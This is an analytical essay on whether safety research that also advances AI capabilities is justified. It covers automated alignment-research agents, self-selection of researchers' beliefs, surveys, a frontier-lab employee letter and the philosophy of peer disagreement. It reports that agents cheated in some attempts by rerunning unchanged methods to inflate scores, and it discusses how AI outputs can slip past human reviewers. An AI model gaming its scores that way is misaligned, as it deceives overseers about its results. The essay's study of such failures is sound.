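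The mix has barely changed since then. The scale rates models relative to a frontier that keeps moving, so it can't show that the level of ability safety research requires has stayed the same since 2023, as the author concludes. The results do show that researchers can usually work with models slightly behind the frontier. This counts against the idea that a safety group has to build frontier models itself, but it is much weaker evidence on whether safety research benefits from AI progress in general.

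Selection is also a problem because people without access to frontier models choose projects that don't require it, so we can't tell from their finished work what they would have studied with access. Anthropic's first reason is especially hard to test this way because it concerns problems that may not appear until models are near human level, and papers from 2019 provide little evidence about those.

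Even if safety research needs better models, it doesn't follow that they should arrive sooner. Suppose researchers need two years with each generation of models to learn most of what they can from it. If a new generation arrives every year, they get stronger models earlier but have only half the time they need to study each generation before the next one arrives. Judging whether this is worthwhile would require comparing what researchers learn from the new models with the danger those models add, and the study measures only whether models were useful.

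### AI systems as alignment researchers

The companies' argument for building more capable models has broadened since 2023, because these models can now do some alignment research themselves as well as be studied. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, say the field has far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. They report that AI agents beat human researchers at one open problem, training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. When Anthropic presented this work in *Automated Alignment Researchers* in April 2026, it asked whether models that help to build their successors could also speed up alignment research.

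*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a broader test. Agents built from Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get it past a model's safeguards. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the result. All five agents could see one another's results before trying again.

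A method's score was the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. If a model scores 40% on a safety test before training and 70% afterwards, the method has closed half the gap, because (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5. Each failure had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the test scores with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if even one test showed no improvement.

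*Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, though they note that other abilities may have suffered.

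The agents' results are harder to compare with people's. The 28 human researchers had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and no chance to revise it after seeing results. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven failures that people worked on, after 6.4 hours on average, but their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic also reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap on deception, while people closed 20%. The human figure is an average over six proposals, and Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best of those. A person with 150 tries would probably have improved too. The agents' real advantage is that their attempts cost much less, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 an hour paid to the researchers.

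In a final experiment, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version hadn't yet gone through most of its alignment training. After 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The comparison favours Sonnet 5, because it was working directly towards the audit that produced both figures.

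These results support part of the companies' case, because capabilities progress produced the agents. They are weaker support for speeding up further, because an existing model improved a slightly stronger one, and the agents mostly refined known techniques (98% of the proposals on sycophancy used the same published method). One could just as well conclude that companies should use their existing models more for safety research.

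### Which problems can AI researchers solve?

The agents had a clear score to aim for, which much of alignment research lacks. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this difference could be disastrous. Capabilities researchers can train a model, test it on the thing they care about and try again, but alignment researchers can't give a possibly dangerous system real power to see whether it abuses that power. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge what the results mean for the real case.

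Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgement goes systematically wrong on such questions. An AI trained to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers overlook. Correct results can also mislead when combined. Suppose three safety tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it only once in a thousand cases, but if they share the same blind spot, all three could miss it once in ten. A company might then release a dangerous model in good faith, even though none of its AI researchers had tried to sabotage anything.

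Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly because of this problem, and they accept that their results may not carry over to research that is harder to check. Their paper was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but a later version softened the title by dropping "reliably" and adding "well-characterized". They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by rerunning an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. The agents weren't trying hard to hide the cheating, but a future model might try harder.

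It is unclear whether AI will speed up safety or capabilities more. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly, because the harder failures may show up only when an agent works for days, which makes every experiment long and expensive. One forecaster rated how easily AI could accelerate ten research areas and gave capabilities an average of 6.45 out of 10 and safety 5.21, an important reason being that capabilities research gets better feedback. The ratings are rough guesses, and a commenter reasonably objected that once AI can do week-long tasks, testing whether a new model is any better at them may take weeks, while many safety experiments will still take minutes or hours.

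AI systems could also help with the checking. *Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes using them for a huge amount of experimental work on the methods people need to evaluate AI research. That would answer part of Bowkis and colleagues' objection, as long as people can tell whether the new methods work.

### Time matters even if AI does the research

Some people want to speed up particular abilities so that AI can take over safety work earlier relative to the danger. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* examines arguments of this kind. The approach makes sense only if those abilities can be separated from the dangerous ones. A commenter on a similar proposal pointed out that nothing is gained if both arrive a day sooner. Alignment researchers who only wanted better AI assistants could get them by waiting six months.

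*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) favors using AI for safety research but expects no clear gap between the first AI that can do expert-level AI research on its own and the wide deployment of powerful agents. If so, AI systems will have little time to do safety research before the dangerous agents are in use, unless somebody slows deployment.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, argues for slowing down in a March 2026 essay. He is enthusiastic about automated alignment research because human researchers are too scarce and too slow. But he argues that even if AI systems do all of the work, how much time they have still matters. He wants any restraint on capabilities to allow alignment research on real systems, including research by AI, and disagrees with people who would give up on technical safety work and campaign only for a slowdown.

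Carlsmith also considers the risks of waiting. He puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%, and an average person's yearly risk of death at 0.75%. If safe superintelligence would remove both, a year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this would be easy to achieve for at least a few years. But if the total risk from misaligned AI were 1%, removing all of it would justify at most ten years of delay based on the risk of other existential catastrophes, or about 16 months based on the average person's risk of death.

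Automating alignment research could make each month of delay in capabilities work more valuable. If AI makes alignment research ten times faster, researchers can do as much in a six-month pause as they would have done in five years at the old speed. That holds only if they can keep using their AI systems during the pause.

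## Why do beliefs sort researchers into different areas, and why does each side misjudge the other?

People choose research areas partly by what they already believe about AI. A researcher who thinks that safety work barely speeds up capabilities has little reason to avoid RLHF, while one who thinks it speeds them up a lot will probably stay away. Beliefs about what advanced AI will look like matter too. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interviewer asked 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 what the first human-level AI would be like. Seven expected something close to the language models of the day, and four expected something quite different. Someone in the first group can learn a lot by experimenting on current models, while someone in the second has more reason to work on theory. (Two of the seven thought researchers should concentrate on language models either way, because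 nobody can study a system that doesn't exist yet.)

Each area therefore fills up with people who thought well of it before they joined. This self-selection makes their opinion of the area hard to interpret, even if they are all honest and good at their jobs.

### A model in which everyone is honest

Suppose an area of mixed work has a true net value of −0.5, where zero means it does as much good as harm. Nobody knows this number. Each researcher makes an honest estimate of it, with a normally distributed random error that has a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall between −1.5 and +0.5. Everyone whose estimate is above zero joins the area, and everyone else works on something different.

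Researchers join only if they overestimate the area's value by more than 0.5, which 31% of them do. Their average error is the height of the bell curve at 0.5 divided by the share of the curve above 0.5, or 0.352 / 0.309 = 1.14. On average, those who join therefore believe the area is worth −0.5 + 1.14 = +0.64. The other 69% underestimate it by an average of 0.352 / 0.691 = 0.51, so on average they believe it is worth −1.01.

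Both groups' estimates are biased, although nobody reasoned badly. The people who stayed out are closer to the truth in this case, but they still think the area is twice as harmful as it is. Only the average of everyone's estimates is right: 0.31 × 0.64 + 0.69 × (−1.01) = −0.5.

If the true value is +0.5 instead, the numbers swap. Now 69% join and believe +1.01, while the 31% who stay out believe −0.64.

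| True value | Share who join | Average belief of those who join | Average belief of those who stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | +0.53 | −1.29 |
| −0.5 | 31% | +0.64 | −1.01 |
| 0 | 50% | +0.80 | −0.80 |
| +0.5 | 69% | +1.01 | −0.64 |
| +1 | 84% | +1.29 | −0.53 |

The people working in the area are enthusiastic in every row, because only enthusiastic people joined. Their enthusiasm grows a little as the area gets better, but real researchers don't report their beliefs on a scale fine enough to tell +0.64 from +1.01. So an outsider who hears that everyone working on a topic thinks it is valuable learns almost nothing about whether it does good or harm. The same is true of an insider who hears that everyone who stayed away thinks it is dangerous.

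The share who join is more informative, since fewer than half join a harmful area and more than half join a good one. But this holds only if people decide by whether they think the area does more good than harm. Suppose the pay is good enough that people join whenever their estimate is above −0.5. Half of all researchers then join the harmful area in the example, and 38% of the recruits think it does slightly more harm than good.

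Larger errors also widen the gap between the two groups. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2, people inside the harmful area estimate +1.43 and people outside estimate −1.79. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the estimates are +0.26 and −0.64. Groups should therefore disagree most on questions that are hard to measure, such as the side effects in Christiano's formula, which nobody has measured well.

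The least realistic assumption is that everyone's errors are independent. If every researcher has read the same persuasive essay and it raises each estimate by 0.7, the average over everyone is +0.2, and asking more people won't help. AI safety is a small field where people read the same few websites, so shared errors are likely.

Polls by CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning), a group that tries to build compassion for all sentient beings into AI, give an idea of how large the gap can be. CaML surveyed a panel of 14 researchers, most of whom focused on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale), and a wider online community. It asked whether extra work on s-risks from AI is more important than extra work on existential risks. On a scale from −5 to +5, the panel averaged +1.2 and the community −1.2. The panel might be right, since its members have thought about the subject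 for longer, but people who focus on s-risks would probably lean that way even if they were wrong. The panel did agree with the community that s-risk research was not on track.

### Selection or the workplace?

Some of the gap between insiders and outsiders may develop only after people join. New employees hear the arguments for their work every day from people they like, and hear the arguments against it mostly from strangers. If they own shares in the company, they have a financial reason not to conclude that it does harm. They gain status by getting results in their area, and rarely by arguing that the area shouldn't exist. People also engage in motivated reasoning, examining unwelcome arguments more closely than welcome ones. Someone who has spent five years on a method will look hard for flaws in a criticism of it and will probably accept a flawed argument in its favor.

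People who stay out face similar pressures. Someone whose friends admired them for turning down a job at an AI company will lose some of that admiration if they change their mind.

Selection only divides the estimates between two groups, so anyone who asks both can still recover the truth, but influence changes the estimates themselves. If a year in the harmful area raises every insider's estimate by 0.3, the insiders' average rises to +0.94 and the overall average rises from −0.5 to −0.41. If outsiders also lower one another's estimates by 0.3, the overall average falls to −0.61; the two influences would cancel out only by luck.

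To tell selection and influence apart, a study would have to ask people for their views before they apply for a job and again a year or two later. It would be fairest to compare applicants who narrowly got a place with those who narrowly missed one, since both wanted to join. If both groups start with the same views and the successful applicants are later more enthusiastic, the workplace probably caused the difference. If the two groups still agree, insiders are enthusiastic mainly because enthusiastic people applied.

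Comparing new employees with veterans would be much easier, but it can mislead because people who lose faith tend to leave. Suppose ten people join with an estimate of +0.6. After two years, five have moved up to +1.4, and the other five have dropped to −0.2 and quit. The average of all ten is still +0.6, but the veterans average +1.4, so the workplace appears to have made them keener. The study therefore has to follow people after they leave. Jacob Coxon, for example, signed the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* as an Anthropic employee and later left the company with a public warning, so a staff survey would have included him in July but not after his departure.

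### What alignment researchers think their colleagues think

Alignment researchers seem to misjudge even one another. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report a survey of about 125 of them in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. All three work at AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research. They recruited people through a post on the forum LessWrong and gave $40 to an AI safety organization for each eligible respondent. Respondents rated their agreement with each statement on a five-point scale, then predicted how the alignment community as a whole would rate it.

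Respondents generally disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities. They also generally disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals, but predicted that the community would see the two kinds of work as incompatible.

More than 60% of the alignment researchers also supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, according to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a longer report that also covers about 250 effective altruists. Many of them must therefore want AI to slow down without wanting safety researchers to drop every project that might speed it up. Berg and colleagues suggest that the respondents think capabilities are advancing so fast that alignment research adds little. That would mean a low value for A × B, though it is a guess about the respondents'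 reasons.

The first statement is also easy to reject. Almost any useful research has *some* probability of advancing capabilities, so even a person who would refuse to work on RLHF might disagree with a ban that broad. Two respondents complained that these questions were unclear. The answers are good evidence that there is no consensus for total abstention, but they provide little evidence of how large a side effect people would accept.

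Several of the respondents' wrong predictions made the community seem more alarmed than it was. Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years, but thought that most of their colleagues did. They were also more hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before AGI than they expected one another to be. Berg and colleagues compare this with the false consensus effect, but that term normally describes people who overestimate how many others agree with them, and these researchers underestimated it.

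They guessed accurately which research directions their colleagues found promising, so they weren't bad at predicting their colleagues in general. One possible explanation is that people can see what their colleagues work on, but learn their views on its ethics mainly from public arguments, where the strictest people write the most. The survey can't test this. If this is right, some researchers may be avoiding mixed projects for fear of disapproval that most of their colleagues don't feel.

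The survey's sample may not represent the field. A commenter on AE Studio's longer report had given up on the survey because it was long and some questions seemed irrelevant, and expected the people who finished it to be junior and less involved in the field. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year, which is a fair answer to the charge that they were hobbyists. They came from organizations including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, though one respondent is enough to put an organization on that list. The survey is also from early 2024, so the answers about timelines are probably out of date.

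AE Studio's longer report describes a simple classifier that predicted the researchers' positions on alignment questions from their scores on personality and moral values, and did significantly better than chance. The most useful score for predicting support of a pause was how much a person valued individual liberty. Both results hint at selection. Personality changes little over a lifetime, so if it helps to predict someone's views, they probably brought part of those views to the job. But the relationship could still be weak, even though the classifier beat chance.

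The other hint comes from AE Studio's survey of effective altruists, which found no significant difference between people with more and less experience in the movement in how promising they thought work on AI risk was. This counts a little against the idea that communities gradually persuade their members that such work is promising. But AE Studio questioned each person only once, so it can't rule out that people who lost faith had already left.

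### Does low concern come from ignorance?

Safety researchers often suspect that other AI researchers are unworried because they don't know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested a similar idea. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and got 111 responses. Only ten came from safety researchers, mostly participants in the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the study.

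Respondents rated how well they knew four safety concepts and four machine learning concepts, and how much they agreed with nine statements. The table shows the average agreement with five of the statements, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
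| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The groups differ a lot on how dangerous AI is, but hardly at all on whether safety work is a waste of time. Industry respondents rejected that idea most firmly, so a safety researcher who thinks engineers despise safety work is probably wrong about most of them. But the safety column deserves little weight, because every average in it is a multiple of one seventh (1.57 is 11/7, for example), which suggests that only seven safety researchers answered these questions.

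Many respondents didn't know the safety literature. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it fairly well or better. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, because those help with almost any goal. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence at all, which doesn't match his own table.) Respondents who knew the safety concepts less well were less worried. Among those less familiar with scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 41% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 15% of those who knew it well.

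Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. He may be partly right, but his data fit a selection effect at least as well. The link between familiarity and scepticism is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated is −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. For familiarity with the alignment problem, the correlation is only −0.10.

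Even that correlation could come from the few safety researchers, who know the vocabulary because they use it at work. They were seven of the 87 people who reached the last part of the survey, or 8%. They scored about 1.4 standard deviations below everyone else on whether the risks are overstated. If they also scored 1.5 to 2 standard deviations higher on familiarity with instrumental convergence, they would produce a correlation of −0.16 to −0.21 by themselves, even if knowing the concept made no difference to anyone else's opinion.

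Cause and effect could also run the other way. Someone who thinks AGI is centuries away has no reason to read about instrumental convergence, just as most people who don't believe in astrology can't describe the twelve houses.

A sceptic could also use the ignorance argument, and conclude that people worry about AI because they don't understand machine learning. Respondents who knew more about Markov random fields, a fairly specialised machine learning tool, were more likely to think that AGI is too far away to worry about (a correlation of 0.28). The data support this version of the argument slightly better than they support Field's.

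Field also ran a small experiment, which is better evidence than the correlations. He randomly gave each respondent one of four short passages. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was an ordinary magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Respondents rated the statements again after reading, and their views had barely changed. If ignorance were the main problem, one might expect the warnings to have changed their views more. But the reading took less than five minutes, and with about 22 people per passage, the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Field also asked everything in one sitting, and he names the lack of a longer follow-up as a limitation. A much better test would randomly assign people to a course lasting several weeks and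 ask them again a year later.

### Why each side's charge seems fair to it

Nobody in the model above is reckless or timid, but each group has some reason to think the other is. The average insider, at +0.64, thinks the average outsider is 1.65 too pessimistic and is giving up valuable research, while that outsider thinks the insider is 1.65 too optimistic and is putting other people at risk. Each blames the whole gap on the other's mistake, although part of it comes from their own.

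The two sides also fear different mistakes. One fears carrying out a project that turns out to be harmful, and the other fears abandoning one that would have helped. Suppose two people agree that a project has a 10% chance of doing harm and a 90% chance of doing good. One thinks the harm would be 20 times as large as the good, so she weighs an expected harm of 0.1 × 20 = 2 against an expected good of 0.9 and rejects the project. The other thinks the harm would be three times as large, so he weighs 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 against 0.9 and goes ahead. She will think he is reckless and he will think she is overcautious, even though they agree about the odds.

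Each side also sees the harms of the other's approach more easily than its benefits. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, everyone could see the surge of investment in AI, but few people outside the company could see what its safety researchers had learned from building it. The benefits of restraint are even harder to see. If MIRI's secrecy delayed dangerous AI by a month, nobody will be able to tell.

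Public arguments then make the other side look worse than it is. Among 100 researchers from the model with a true value of −0.5, the most enthusiastic will have an estimate of about +2 and the most hostile about −3. If those two write the essays, readers see a gap of five, which is three times the gap between the two groups' averages. About a third of the researchers have estimates between −0.5 and +0.5, and they have little reason to write because they think the area makes hardly any difference. A researcher who answers the other side's best-known essay will therefore usually be answering someone whose view is much more extreme than is typical for that side.

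This explanation comes from reasoning, not from psychological studies of the researchers, but it fits some of what they say. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* asked the 17 experts what mistakes the AI safety movement had made. Some said it had encouraged a race by supporting the leading AGI companies, and others said it had campaigned for an unhelpful pause. Both criticisms came from people selected because they take existential risk seriously. Many of the experts also criticised MIRI, but the MIRI staff whom the interviewer approached were unavailable, so nobody from the strictest part of the field could respond.

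People's motives or temperament might help explain why they believe that RLHF brought AGI closer by four days or by eight weeks, but have no bearing on which is right. Each side is still tempted to explain the other's beliefs this way. Critics of mixed work point to salaries and shares, and its defenders can point out that alignment researchers score above the general population on neuroticism, a tendency towards negative emotions, according to Berg and colleagues.

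These accusations can also change who joins which side. When Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten for staying friendly with AI companies, he noted that most AI researchers outside safety were neutral or friendly towards it. He feared a hostile campaign would make them see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists, as a faction trying to destroy their way of life. Fewer researchers would then move into safety, and the two groups would have even less in common.

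### Do capabilities researchers and safety researchers form two camps?

If researchers sorted themselves only by how dangerous they think AI is, the people who make models more capable should be the least worried. *Pacing the Frontier* is a partial test of this, because its signatories had to work at a frontier AI company but could do any job there. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development, in case the world needs them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the statement does not call for a stop or a pause.

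A copy of the list from 28 July shows 1,134 signatories, of whom 867 gave their names. Safety researchers are well represented, but at least seven signatories have job titles in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and at least five in reinforcement learning, which companies use to make models better at difficult tasks. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed, as did Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic. He wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that models do more of his team's work every month and have significantly increased its rate of progress. He thinks it is prudent to be able to slow down because a rapid acceleration "might be dangerous for society".

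Another signatory, David Clyde, works on pretraining at OpenAI and is "quite afraid" of every path he can see that doesn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Geoff Penington of OpenAI in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Penington used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, and now half wishes they were harder.

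These people evidently have a reason for building AI other than thinking it is safe. The letter suggests that the reason is competition, which puts any company or country that slows down alone at a disadvantage. A researcher who believes this can, without contradiction, work on capabilities and sign a request for a coordinated slowdown. The difference between them and someone like Soares, who asks people to stop advancing capabilities now, may be how much they think one person or company achieves by stopping alone.

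The signatories don't all agree about the danger either. In the comments on *Pacing the Frontier*, Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic writes that the current pace is not yet dangerous, while his colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell writes that the industry's project is "insane and suicidal" without international governance. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks an attempt to slow AI down could do more harm than good, but he signed because he thinks a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.

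The letter shows that some people who advance capabilities are worried, but not how common the worry is. Its signatories are a self-selected group too. Mowshowitz cites Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn and found that about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed. The other 96% may disagree, may never have seen the letter, or may not want their employer to find their name on it. By 2 August the number of signatures had risen to 1,324 (Willison, 2026), which is still a small minority. The request is also mild enough that people can support it for very different reasons.

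In Trask's count, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The gap could again come from selection, influence or both. Anthropic's cautious image may attract more people who worry about AI, but its chief executive and several of its founders also signed, which made it safer for employees to do the same. We can't tell from the signatures alone which mattered more.

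The reactions to the letter were a good example of people arguing against a position that hardly anyone they were addressing held. Mowshowitz complains that many opponents ignored the difference between preparing for a slowdown and starting one, and that some cried "international tyranny". From the other direction, Soares accused the signatories of playing down the danger. He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% chance or a 90% chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz found some of Soares's criticism too harsh, since getting so many people to sign required vaguer wording.

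Field's survey and the letter suggest that "capabilities researchers" covers at least two different groups. Most of Field's academics and engineers doubt that current methods can produce AGI, and many of them think the risks are overstated. The people who signed the letter work at companies that believe they are close to automating AI research, and many of them are frightened by the pace. Telling Field's respondents about instrumental convergence might change some minds. Telling Nicholas Joseph would be pointless, because he already thinks a rapid acceleration might be dangerous and leads pretraining anyway.

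## Can two informed researchers disagree and both be reasonable?

Self-selection can sort honest people into groups with opposite beliefs about the same research area. Honesty doesn't make either group reasonable, since people can sincerely believe in astrology. Someone who says that "reasonable people can disagree" about mixed research might mean that both beliefs fit the evidence, that both sides' choices are defensible, or only that everyone is sincere. They can't sensibly mean that two contradictory beliefs are both true.

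### Truth, reasons, choices and sincerity

Suppose Maya and Tom are safety researchers whose group has found a new way to train models on human feedback, and they have to decide whether to publish it. Maya thinks other labs would find the method within a year anyway, and Tom thinks they wouldn't. One of them is wrong, even if both have thought about it carefully.

A researcher who is wrong may still have a reasonable belief, because good evidence sometimes misleads. In *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, the philosopher Richard Feldman imagines two people who hear an evening forecast of rain. One goes to bed early, while the other stays up and hears a revised forecast of dry weather. They wake up with opposite but reasonable beliefs. Once they talk and the early sleeper learns of the later forecast, though, it is hard to see how he could reasonably go on expecting rain.

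A choice can be defensible even when nobody has good grounds for believing it's the right one. In another of Feldman's examples, two people on their way to an important meeting reach a fork that isn't on their map, and one goes left while the other goes right. Both choices are defensible because standing still would be worse, but neither has any reason to believe their road is the correct one. In the same way, Maya could work on human feedback and Tom on something else while both admit they don't know which topic is better.

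People also confuse useful beliefs with well-supported ones. A hostage may be more likely to survive if he believes he will go free, but that isn't evidence that he will. A researcher may work harder if she is sure her project will prevent a catastrophe, but that isn't evidence that it will, either. Sincerity shows even less about whether a belief is well supported, because Maya could sincerely report a belief she formed by ignoring half of what she had read.

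### Can the same evidence support opposite beliefs?

Feldman thinks two researchers with the same evidence can't reasonably disagree. According to his uniqueness thesis, a body of evidence justifies at most one attitude towards a claim, which may be belief, disbelief or suspended judgement. He describes a detective who has strong evidence against Lefty and equally strong evidence against Righty, and who knows that only one of them can be guilty. She and any other detective with the same evidence should suspend judgement, because everything that incriminates Lefty also counts in Righty's favor.

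Maya might point to methods that several labs discovered at about the same time, and Tom to chain-of-thought prompting, which according to Conjecture took a few years to spread. If the two pieces of evidence are equally strong, the uniqueness thesis implies that both researchers should say they don't know what other labs would find.

Maya could answer that she gives more weight to the simultaneous discoveries. Feldman would ask her why. If she has a reason, she can share it and Tom can examine it. Without one, she has no good grounds for a conclusion that depends on that extra weight.

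Permissivism, the opposing view, holds that the same evidence can make more than one attitude rational. Feldman quotes the philosopher Gideon Rosen, who points to divided juries and to palaeontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. It would be harsh to call all but one group of palaeontologists irrational. Researchers often have to weigh one virtue of a theory against another, and no known rule determines exactly how much weight each should get.

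Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, tests permissivism on two doctors who have examined the same patient and read the same literature. One theory of the illness is simpler, and the other fits the data slightly better. The first doctor cares more about simplicity and gives the simpler theory a 65% probability, while his colleague gives it 35%. If the simpler theory is true, the patient needs an excruciatingly painful treatment. Christensen thinks the first doctor can't admit that his colleague's estimate is just as well supported and then order the treatment because he happens to hold a different estimate. If his colleague's way of weighing evidence is generally as accurate as his, he has no reason to expect his own estimate to be right this time. If it is less accurate, he shouldn't call it equally rational.

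In *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005), Roger White objects that permissivism would make belief arbitrary. If the evidence permits both belief and disbelief, Maya could take a pill that gives her one or the other at random and end up with a rational belief either way, so careful thought about the evidence would seem pointless.

Permissivists can reply that Maya thinks her standards for weighing evidence lead to the truth, so taking a random pill looks worse to her than following those standards. *On “Epistemic Permissiveness”* argues that White's arguments against the most extreme form of permissivism fail, and *Plausible Permissivism* argues that the usual motivations for uniqueness either rest on a misunderstanding of permissivism or beg the question. Philosophers still disagree about whether permissivism is true.

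It makes less difference to researchers than one might expect. A permissivist doesn't have to accept every estimate as rational. If the rational estimates for Maya's claim run from 40% to 70%, her 80% and Tom's 30% are both outside the range. Christensen points out that a large enough gap between two people's estimates is itself evidence that at least one of them has made a mistake. Walker also argues, in *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement*, that permissivism often fails to make both sides of a philosophical dispute faultless.

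Uniqueness is also less strict than it sounds. Christensen notes that the one rational attitude may be a range instead of a single number. When evidence is as thin as it is on the side effects of safety research, that range might be 30% to 80%. Both views therefore allow a lot of uncertainty, but neither gives much support to two people who have read the same evidence and are each nearly certain that the other is wrong.

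### Should Maya change her mind because Tom disagrees?

Suppose Maya thinks there is an 80% chance that other labs will find the method within a year, and Tom thinks the chance is 30%. They have told each other everything they know about the question, and their past forecasts have been equally accurate. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers.

Maya and Tom both think that publishing would do half as much harm as good if other labs would soon find the method anyway, and twice as much harm as good if they wouldn't. Maya thinks there is an 80% chance that other labs would soon find it, so she expects 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 units of harm for each unit of good, and wants to publish. Tom thinks the chance is 30%, so he expects 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.55 units of harm for each unit of good, and does not want to publish.

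Christensen would advise Maya and Tom to meet roughly in the middle. He compares such cases to two friends who divide a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45. They have always been equally good at this, so neither should stay confident after hearing the other's answer. If Maya and Tom both move to 55%, the expected harm is 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.18, and neither should want to publish. Maya now knows that someone as good as she is got a different answer, which makes it more likely that she made a mistake, even though she has learned nothing new about other labs.

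Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the same "equal weight view" by asking what happens if people favor their own judgment. Imagine that Maya and Tom disagree about 20 projects, and she is 70% confident each time that she is right. She should then expect to have been right about 14 of them. If the cases are independent, she should be 95% sure that she has been right more often than Tom. But nobody has checked how any of the projects turned out, so she has no evidence that she is the better judge.

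The philosopher Thomas Kelly disagreed in a 2005 paper that both Christensen and Elga discuss. If the evidence supports 80% and Maya read it correctly, then Tom made a mistake and should be the one to change his estimate. Kelly saw no reason for Maya to give up a correct judgement because of Tom's mistake. He may be right about what the evidence supports, but his argument doesn't help the two researchers much, since Tom also thinks he read the evidence correctly.

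Christensen answers with the example of a diner whose 17 companions, all experts at mental arithmetic, agree on a different answer from his. The diner would be irrational to stay just as confident, even if he turned out to be right. Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, still rejects equal weight but counts peers' opinions as evidence, so enough independent peers can outweigh the original evidence. On this view, Maya would lower her estimate somewhat, though not necessarily to the halfway point.

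Christensen finds his own advice hard to follow. In an interview with 3:16 AM, he said that he is less confident in it than he would be if all excellent philosophers accepted it, but that he suspects he is still more confident than the advice allows.

All this advice depends on who counts as a peer. Elga describes Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be as reliable as herself about abortion, and the equal weight view doesn't require her to change her mind. Disputes about mixed research usually involve related disagreements too. Tom may think Maya is also wrong about timelines, about whether human feedback makes models safer, and about which companies to trust.

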